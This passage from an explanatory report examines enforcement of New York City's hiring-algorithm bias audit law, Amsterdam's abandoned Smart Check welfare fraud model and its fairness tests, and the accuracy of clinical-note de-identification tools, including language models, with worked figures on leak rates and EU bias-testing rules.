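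These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out such audits. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for reviews but did not use it, nor did it consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had agreed to give technical help. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) see the different results as a sign that the department's review criteria did not cover all the law's requirements. A reviewer who confirms that a company has posted an audit may not notice, for example, that the test data are unsuitable.

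The 17 violations the Comptroller counted are only potential, and several may belong to the same company, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. All 32 companies were also already known to have published audits, so the comparison shows that the department's checks were weak, but not how many other employers failed to publish a required audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of them. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead. Complaints would probably be few even if every call got through, because applicants who never received a notice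 may not know that software assessed them.

Mayuga also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous administration had given it no new resources. These limits help to explain the shallow reviews, but they make the failure to consult the technology office harder to defend.

### The department's response and 2026

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, train staff, seek technical advice, and monitor whether employers renew their audits. It also promised to use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

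However, it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found, although it might look at some. Handling complaints better will do little to catch employers whose violations give applicants no reason to complain.

The department has since become much more active in other areas. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a lawsuit over delivery workers' pay and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees, but it lists no case under Local Law 144.

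By November, the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale also names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. No 2026 case under the bias audit law has been widely reported, though the department may have acted without publicity. In August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.

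### The case for and against the law

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it makes employers obtain and publish selection rates by group, even if they have never compared them before. Regulators, researchers and applicants' lawyers can then examine the figures. Gerchick and colleagues could find faults in 116 audits because the law had made employers publish them. The requirement to report combinations of sex and race is also valuable, since an employer that checked each separately could miss a gap like the one in the example with Black women.

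Critics can fairly reply that the published number is too narrow to show that a tool is fair, and that companies use it to claim fairness anyway. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", and an auditor that "passed" tools even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. Employers and applicants who trust such statements may be less likely to look for problems than if there had been no audit.

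Weak enforcement also gives employers a reason to avoid auditing. Publishing a low ratio may give evidence to someone who wants to sue for discrimination, but an employer that decides the law does not cover its tool publishes nothing and has so far run little risk of a fine.

Illinois and Connecticut regulate hiring tools differently. Cunningham and Witt explain that Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026 and also requires notice, though it has postponed the detailed rules. An employer there that never measures its selection rates may not know that it is breaking the law. Connecticut's law, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires disclosure rather than bias audits. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test their tools even though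 they don't have to publish the results.

Some of New York's problems have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the department before they use a tool, that the department publish all audits in one place, and that auditors show how much missing data could change the ratios. A register would let the department see which employers had not renewed their audits without waiting for a complaint. It would not cover employers who say they are exempt because people make the decision. That exemption depends largely on the department's own definition of "substantially assist or replace", which the department could propose to widen without a new law.

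## Amsterdam's test of a welfare screening model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and would continue with it only if the city could be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. This is a stricter condition than New York City sets for employers, who can publish a poor bias audit and keep using the tool. Amsterdam tried the model on real applications in 2023, could not meet the condition and ended the project.

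The case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of the model, its code and internal documents. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city officials to run on them. The officials sent back totals for each group, which the journalists had to trust. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, though the main results held.

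### What the city hoped to improve

Dutch authorities had a bad record with such systems. An algorithm used to find fraud in childcare benefits contributed to a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' selection, so that the city would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer and More* (2025) explains that catching errors early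 can also help applicants, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. The city expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### A model that caseworkers could read

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged an application if the estimated risk was above 0.56.

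For example, suppose an applicant's number of addresses contributes 0.2 to the log-odds and everything else contributes another 0.2. The total of 0.4 corresponds to a risk of 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the addresses' contribution, the risk would be 0.55 and the model would not flag it. The explanation is exact because the contributions are part of the model's own calculation, not an approximation made afterwards. But like the Shapley shares in the hospital example, it helps a caseworker spot a wrong input more than a wrong weight.

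Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, describes how staff handled a flagged application. One enforcement employee checked whether it needed investigation, a second investigated it and advised on the outcome, and someone from the income department made the decision. Staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation. The city wrote instructions and trained employees to prevent automation bias. However, the bias tests measured the model's flags, so they do not show whether employees rejected incorrect flags.

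### Choosing a measure of fairness

The model did not use sex, nationality or age, but other inputs can be linked to them. To check whether it treated groups differently, the city needed those characteristics for the test cases, and using such sensitive data raises its own privacy problems. In the main test before the pilot, the model scored applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, and the city compared the wrong flags across groups.

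There are several ways to make that comparison. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, out of applicants who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
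| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The share flagged is a selection rate, like those used to calculate New York's impact ratios, except that being selected here is a burden. The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The last measure differs because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

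The city chose the false positive share. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide to bias testing, recommends looking at wrong flags when a system can hurt the people it selects. If two groups have the same false positive share, a randomly chosen member of either group is equally likely to face a needless investigation. The city preferred this measure to the false discovery rate, which it thought reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

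The drawback appears when the groups differ in prevalence, the share of applications that really need investigation (often called the base rate). Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and the model detects half of the applications that need investigation:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need investigation | 400 | 600 |
| Correctly flagged | 200 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 120 |
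| False positive share | 12% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 120/600 = 20% | 120/400 = 30% |
| False discovery rate | 120/320 = 37.5% | 120/420 = 28.6% |

The model is fair by the city's measure, but both groups could complain. Among people with sound applications, those in group B are one and a half times as likely to be investigated as those in group A. But a larger share of the flags against people in group A are wrong.

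The first conflict is unavoidable, since

false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − prevalence)

If two groups have equal false positive shares but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no wrong flags. Flagging only 200 of the 600 faulty applications in group B would make the false discovery rates equal, but the model would then detect a third of the faults there and half of those in group A. Some gaps can shrink together, but no adjustment closes all of them. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem by comparing it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Prevalence did differ in the city's data, where the published figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation.

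All these measures also depend on who decides that a flag was wrong. The city admitted that labelling a case as worth investigating was open to interpretation. If experts were too quick to confirm suspicions about non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags would have counted as correct, and the model would have looked fairer than it was.

### Changing the weight of past cases

The first results, in May 2022, showed that non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

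The city responded by reweighting the training data, which consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. In this method, some past cases count for more than others while the model is being trained. A standard way to set the weights is

weight = expected number of cases / actual number of cases

where the expected number is how many there would be if nationality and outcome were unrelated. With 1,000 invented cases, half from each group, the weights would be:

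| Past cases | Actual number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation needed | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not needed | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, investigation needed | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not needed | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

Before reweighting, 60% of non-Western cases and 40% of Western cases needed investigation. After reweighting, the share is 50% for both groups. If non-Western applicants tend to have more addresses on file, the number of addresses would help predict the outcome in the original data partly because it is correlated with nationality. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer helps predict the outcome, so the model relies less on the number of addresses unless it also helps distinguish cases within each group. The finished model still does not use nationality as an input.

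The new weights offset some of the caseworkers' prejudice if that caused the original gap, but they remove useful information if the gap was real. The calculation is the same either way, and it does not correct the label on any individual case.

On the earlier data, reweighting made the false positive shares almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as the city wanted. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants also grew, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city had not tried to correct these other differences, and it later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

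*Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes an earlier study of such corrections, which a researcher named Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020. Goedhart found that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work as promised, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

### The welfare clients' advice

The city also consulted the people Smart Check would affect. Its Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, they discussed the model's data, purpose and bias tests in detail.

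In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered treating age as a sign of risk discriminatory, and it objected to the lack of democratic control. It also argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. Passing a bias test would not resolve this last objection, because a model with identical error rates for every group would still process the data of the other 97%.

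The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefit system and feared another scandal. The council's advice improved the model, but the council could not stop it. Elected city councillors had even less influence at this stage, because they learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

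### What happened in the pilot

By spring 2023, the reweighted model looked promising. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city reported in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot would test both claims on live applications, and the team knew the project was unlikely to survive if the bias came back.

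Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model between spring and August 2023. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly selected at each stage:

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model, earlier data | Reweighted model, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost no difference | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

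According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' suspicions. The city's research platform instead reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight on performance because they published the totals behind it, while the city's summary gives no figures.

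The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because a pilot with 1,600 applicants can show a 22% difference and still leave it unclear whether the model caused it. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the rates were instead 20% and 24.4%, an unbiased model would produce a gap that large only about one time in 30.

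The comparison with caseworkers is also limited because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their selection during the pilot, leaving no human selection from the same months to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications. The city could have compared accuracy and bias fairly by randomly assigning some applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model.

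### Why the results changed

The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as needing investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data overestimates the risk for ordinary applicants. If half of the training cases needed investigation and 7% of live applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean a real risk of about 9%:

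(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096, and 0.096 / 1.096 ≈ 9%

The city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.93 to flag only applications that were more likely than not to need investigation. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

The change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting balanced the groups in the earlier data, but that did not guarantee balance among new applicants. The earlier test cases were from 2021 and early 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and according to the city's handbook, patterns from before and after such a disruption can differ. If the gap between the groups had narrowed by 2023, reweighting based on the old gap would have overcorrected and biased the model against Dutch applicants. That would not explain the result for women, whom the reweighting had not targeted, although the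 case of parents shows that correcting one difference can disturb another. Investigators may also have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences, and some of the change may have been chance. The published results cannot separate these explanations.

### The decision to stop

De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended that the city stop. He thought the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

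Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot later that month. He said afterwards that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Hardly any system could meet the condition of preventing discrimination with certainty, because a test on a limited number of people always leaves some doubt. The handbook recommends a more practical approach, in which the city and the people affected agree in advance how large a gap is acceptable on each measure. With a numerical limit, the team could have calculated how many applications it needed to test, and it would have been harder to argue for another year of adjustments after a disappointing result. Still, the strict condition had the advantage that the city could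 stop because of doubt alone, without proof of discrimination.

Even a numerical limit might not settle whether a model is legal. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that both lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Three readings of the outcome

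The city's research platform presents the project as a success for public participation, crediting the Participation Council with raising the main concerns and helping the team remove inputs that could discriminate. De Koning also defends the approach as scientific because the city set out to test whether the model would work instead of assuming it would. This view has considerable merit, since the pilot exposed problems that tests on old data had missed, and the city stopped after a few months, whereas the childcare scandal had lasted for years. But some applicants may have faced needless investigations during those months, and the council had asked the city to stop before any of them applied.

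Critics think that no amount of testing could have made the project acceptable. De Zwart says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". De Zwart also objected that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background, and, more basically, that past data cannot justify predictions about how individual citizens will behave. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, says the group distrusted the model from the start. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also stresses that the system failed despite all the effort, but leaves open whether a better one could succeed.

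Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, considers what counts as bias and when profiling is justified to be political questions, and worries that the many protocols obscured them. The money could also have paid for more staff to talk to people in need. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher whom the city thanks in its handbook, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, not adding "some optimization on top". Weerts finds it hard to say whether governments should therefore stop using algorithms to detect fraud.

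Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping was also a decision to go back to caseworkers, whose selections the city's own analysis found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human decision-makers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet agrees that the existing process discriminates, and says the council had always pointed this out, but does not see it as a reason to add a model.

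Berkers and Chen are right that the model should be compared with the caseworkers rather than with a perfect system. But this comparison does not favor Smart Check much, because in the pilot it seems to have had the same kinds of bias as the caseworkers and about the same accuracy, while sending more people to investigators. Their argument better supports testing the caseworkers as well, which the city could do with the methods it developed for the model. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

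## Removing personal details from medical records

Privacy law limits how hospitals can share clinical notes with researchers, so hospitals often de-identify the notes first by removing details that could reveal who the patient is. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lists 18 kinds of detail to remove, including names, places smaller than a state, dates other than the year, phone numbers and medical record numbers. European law protects any information about a person who can be identified, and has no such list.

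Removing names and addresses does not guarantee anonymity. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. Its researchers used information in news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

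### How the software finds identifiers

Older programs use rules and word lists. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes one built for nursing notes. The program looks up each word in lists of patients, staff, common names and nearby towns. If a name is also an ordinary word or a medical term, the program removes it only when the context suggests a person, for example after "Dr." or next to another name. It finds dates and phone numbers by their format, but keeps a number if a term such as "Tidal Volume" comes before it.

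Other programs learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. These programs use context more, but they still have trouble with names that are also ordinary words. One trained model in *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* missed nine names, all of them also dictionary words, such as "Guy" in "saw Guy in PT".

A language model needs only instructions and perhaps some examples to find personal details in medical records. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a toolkit that runs one on a single workstation, so no text leaves the hospital. The model lists the identifiers in each passage. Ordinary code then finds those words in the note and ignores any the model made up. The toolkit removes anything that at least one of its detectors reports. If a detector crashes, the toolkit returns nothing,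 because otherwise a crash could look like a note without identifiers.

The software then replaces each identifier with a label such as "NAME" or with an invented identifier. Dates need more care because researchers often study how long things take. Neamatullah and colleagues' program moves all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, so a ten-day stay is still ten days long. Finally, people read some or all of the notes to look for identifiers the software missed.

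### Why a missed identifier costs more

A needless redaction removes a word that a researcher might have used, but a missed identifier can reveal who has an illness, and the hospital cannot undo this once others have copies of the note. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* calls some identifiers, such as medical record numbers, critical because a single miss can identify a patient and oblige the hospital to disclose a breach immediately.

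If a leak is *k* times as harmful as a needless redaction, the software should remove a word whenever the probability that it is an identifier is above

1 / (k + 1)

If leaking an identifier is 99 times as harmful as removing a harmless word, the tool should remove any word with more than a 1% chance of being an identifier. This will also remove many harmless words, so a low positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of removed items that were identifiers, can be acceptable for the sake of safety.

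De-identification tools can also remove too much harmless text. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested the small language model Llama-3-8B, which caught 99% of identifiers, but less than 8% of what it flagged was actually an identifier. At those rates it would remove nearly half of all the words in the study's records, and it did remove diagnoses and symptoms. Tools differ widely in how much harmless text they remove. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), a detector from OpenAI removed 11.5% of the harmless text in primary-care notes, while the paper's own model removed 0.3%.

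*Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that language models may also change clinically relevant facts when they rewrite the whole note. One small model in the test by Kuo and colleagues invented an injury and a doctor's appointment.

### Leaks in 10,000 notes

Kuo and colleagues collected 3,650 records from a UK hospital group. The records contained 17,496 identifying words, or about 4.8 per record. A tool that detects 99% of such words would miss about 480 of the roughly 48,000 in 10,000 similar records. It would miss more in longer notes. The 100 cancer notes that Palacios and colleagues took from Texas Children's Hospital contained an average of 53 identifiers each, so the same tool would miss about 5,300 in 10,000 such notes.

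If misses were independent, the share of notes with at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99ᵐ

where *m* is the number of identifiers in a note. That gives 4.7% for the UK records and 41% for the Texas notes. In practice misses probably cluster, so fewer notes would leak but some would leak several times.

Most leaks would not name a patient. Only 31 of the 6,901 name words in the UK records belonged to patients, and nearly all the rest belonged to staff. In 10,000 records, about 85 words would come from patients' names, and the tool would fail to remove about one of them.

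How many notes must a reviewer read to find a leak? The arithmetic is the same as for a statistical gate: if a share *r* of the notes leak, a random sample of about 3/*r* notes has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a collection of 10,000 notes, the reviewer needs fewer than this because they never draw the same note twice, and far fewer when leaks are very rare:

| Notes with a leak | Notes to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
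|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | 294 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,590 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

Reviewing a sample can therefore reveal that a tool fails often, but to find a single leaked name the reviewer has to read almost every note. The table's figures also depend on reviewers noticing every leak in the notes they read. If they notice only 80%, they need to read about 370 notes instead of 294.

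Neamatullah and colleagues found that clinicians could de-identify about 18,000 words an hour. At that speed, de-identifying 294 of the UK records would take about two hours, while the same number of the much longer Texas notes would take more than 25 hours.

*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* reports that two auditors checked 400 de-identified Japanese narratives and found no remaining direct identifiers. Even if the sample had been fully random and the auditors had missed nothing, up to about 0.75% of narratives could still contain direct identifiers. The paper acknowledges that there may be leaks outside the sample.

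Software can make a small human sample go further. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examines a tool that removes signs of race from case narratives before prosecutors decide on charges. A language model looked for missed redactions, and people labelled a small random sample to correct its errors. In a simplified version,

estimated leak rate = model's rate on all notes + (people's rate − model's rate) in the sample

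Suppose the model flags 6% of 10,000 notes. In a random sample of 400 notes, it flags 20 (5%), but people find leaks in only 12 (3%), including some notes the model didn't flag. The estimated share of notes with leaks is 6% + (3% − 5%) = 4%. This corrects for leaks that both the redaction tool and the model miss, but not for those that people also miss.

### Recent tests on hospital notes

Kuo and colleagues tested nine models and tools on radiology and pathology records. The table shows detection rates for some of them:

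| Tool | Names | Dates | Record numbers | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 97.6% | 98.1% | 91.3% | 97.2% |
| AnonCAT, as supplied | 98.1% | 82.4% | 52.8% | 23.6% |
| AnonCAT, after local training | 78.5% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4, with ten examples | 98.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 99.4% |

AnonCAT at first missed most phone numbers because it did not recognise the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers. Training it on 365 local records fixed this, but it then missed more than a fifth of names. A hospital that retested only phone numbers would have seen the improvement but not the missed names.

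GPT-4's overall detection rate was 92.4%, compared with 95.0% for Azure, although GPT-4 looks best in the table. The overall rate implies that GPT-4 caught only about 80% of the identifiers in other categories, which were mostly hospital names and details about staff. It also did much worse on X-ray reports of bones and joints than on pathology reports, which follow a template.

Palacios and colleagues tested newer models. On the Texas notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a detection rate of 96.0% and a PPV of 88.3%. Stanford's TiDE, a purpose-built tool, detected 75.9%. It found every medical record number but only 65% of places, 48% of phone numbers and 16% of other identifying codes. (TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's details, which it did not have here, though on a second set of notes the list made almost no difference.)

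Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, so a good overall rate could hide poor results on other types. Sonnet 4.6 found only about 55% of the other identifying codes. It also missed local names that HIPAA's list does not explicitly include, such as "TCH" for the hospital and "Mark Wallace Tower" for a building. When the researchers added such categories to the instructions, missed local identifiers fell from 61 to 13, but PPV fell from 88% to 81%. They wrote the new instructions after studying the model's mistakes on the same notes, so the improvement may be smaller on other notes.

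Burkin's toolkit found 879 of the 889 identifiers (98.9%) in a set of US nursing notes, but about 46% of what it removed was not identifying. A more selective version found 96.5% of the identifiers, and about 17% of what it removed was not identifying. The notes were real, but other researchers had already replaced the identifiers with realistic fake ones.

A tool that misses only a few identifiers can still make serious mistakes. *ClinFly* removed 443 of 449 identifiers from 50 medical reports, but three of the six it missed were the maiden name of the patient's mother. In *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, the best model left names in four of 3,000 emergency notes, and one of those names was a patient's.

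Adding a second AI check has produced mixed results at best. When Burkin asked the language model to review its own findings, the model discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers, while positive predictive value (PPV) rose by only 3 points. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several steps or models, and none gave a better balance of detection rate and PPV than a single pass with good instructions. In *Morpheus* (2026), which tests a tool for Greek clinical notes, a final automated review caught both leaked phone numbers but none of the leaked names of institutions.

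### What human reviewers miss

People overlook many identifiers when they work from the original notes. In the study by Neamatullah and colleagues, a clinician working alone found 81% of the identifiers on average, with individual results ranging from 63% to 94%. Two clinicians together found 94%, and three found 98%. If their misses had been independent, two would have found at least 96% and three at least 99%, so the clinicians tended to miss the same identifiers. Kuo and colleagues' clinicians did much better, agreeing on almost every word. Whenever they disagreed, one of them had not noticed an identifier.

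Several reviewers can also miss the same identifiers. The annotators at Texas Children's Hospital overlooked many local abbreviations and building names. The language models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were identifiers. After the researchers corrected the annotations on ten notes, Sonnet 4.6's detection rate on those notes with the original instructions fell from 97% to 85%. They had chosen the ten notes with the most disagreements, so the effect on the rest is probably smaller. Still, any tool's published detection rate may be too high if the people who marked the test notes missed the same identifiers as the tool.

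Much less is known about what people miss when they review notes that software has already redacted. In *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*, two eye doctors reread all 480 redacted notes and found ten remaining identifiers: seven names of private clinics, two mistyped dates and an address. Neamatullah and colleagues gave each of 14 reviewers about 130 redacted notes and offered a reward to whoever found the most remaining identifiers. Neither study measured how many identifiers the reviewers overlooked.

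No published study appears to have measured how many missed identifiers ordinary reviewers catch in masked notes. This matters because a page full of labels such as "NAME" may give the impression that the software has caught everything. An organisation could test its own reviewers by leaving some known identifiers in a set of redacted notes and counting how many they catch. The closest published evidence comes from experiments on notes in which invented details replaced the real identifiers.

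### Hiding real details among invented ones

Replacing identifiers with realistic surrogates helps hide any that the software misses. An example on KP Researcher Profiles describes a 64-year-old "Mr. Jones" who arrives with "his son Doug". The surname and age are invented, but Doug is a real name that the software missed. A reader who sees only the finished note cannot tell that Doug is the real name. If the software had masked the surname and age instead, the reader could tell.

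Carrell, Malin and colleagues tested this idea with three readers and 81 notes in *Hiding in plain sight* (2013). They concluded that surrogates could hide about 90% of leaked identifiers. If a tool detects 95% of identifiers and surrogates hide 90% of the rest, 0.5% are exposed. However, the hidden details are still in the text, and someone who knows the family might recognise them.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Four readers searched hard for leaks in 200 notes and found about 27% of the leaks, but only 37% of their guesses were right. In another test, an attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the released notes, trained software on those marks and applied it to the other half. Names that the attacker's software missed were likely to be ones the hospital's software had also missed. This method exposed 68% of the leaks, though nearly half of the attacker's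 guesses were wrong.

How well surrogates hide a missed name depends on how the software chooses them. If it changes "Smith" to "Jones" in 19 places and misses the twentieth, the remaining "Smith" is easy to spot. Choosing a new name at random each time would hide it better, but readers would struggle to follow who is who.

Surrogates make leaked details hard to spot for reviewers as well as attackers. The four readers missed about 73% of the leaks although they were looking for them, and a hospital employee checking the finished notes might do no better. Reviewers should check a masked version, or one that marks every replacement, before the software produces the final text. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a process in which TiDE finds identifiers, software replaces them and people check the results. That check is much more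 useful if the reviewers can see which words the software replaced.

### When privacy gets in the way of bias testing

A de-identification tool might protect some patients worse than others, for example by missing more surnames from one ethnic group. To check for this, a hospital has to compare detection rates by ethnicity. Palacios and colleagues could not do this because they had never extracted the details that would define the groups, which were among the details they were removing. Neamatullah and colleagues' program removes references to ethnicity and to holidays such as Ramadan, although HIPAA does not require this. Removing them protects patients but makes it harder for researchers to use the notes to test other medical software for bias.

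The hospital could keep ethnicity in a separate, protected file and use it only for testing. European data protection law restricts such use because ethnicity, like health, religion and sexual orientation, is a special category of data. (Sex, age and nationality are not on that list.) The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed.

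The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened the exception. It replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which also covers deployers (organisations that use AI systems) and providers of other AI systems and models. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, so organisations do not have to wait for the postponed rules on high-risk systems.

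For the newly covered organisations, the data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who uses the exception must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, including by replacing identities with codes.
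- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with records of who used the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

A hospital could probably use this exception to test its de-identification software, since leaks affect patients' right to privacy. But the fourth condition seems to prevent it from giving the data to an outside auditor. The hospital could instead run the auditor's tests itself and return only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. The duty to delete the data is also a problem, because the hospital may want to repeat the test when the vendor updates the software.

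Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The legal text states this only in the paragraph on the newly covered organisations. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, which will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

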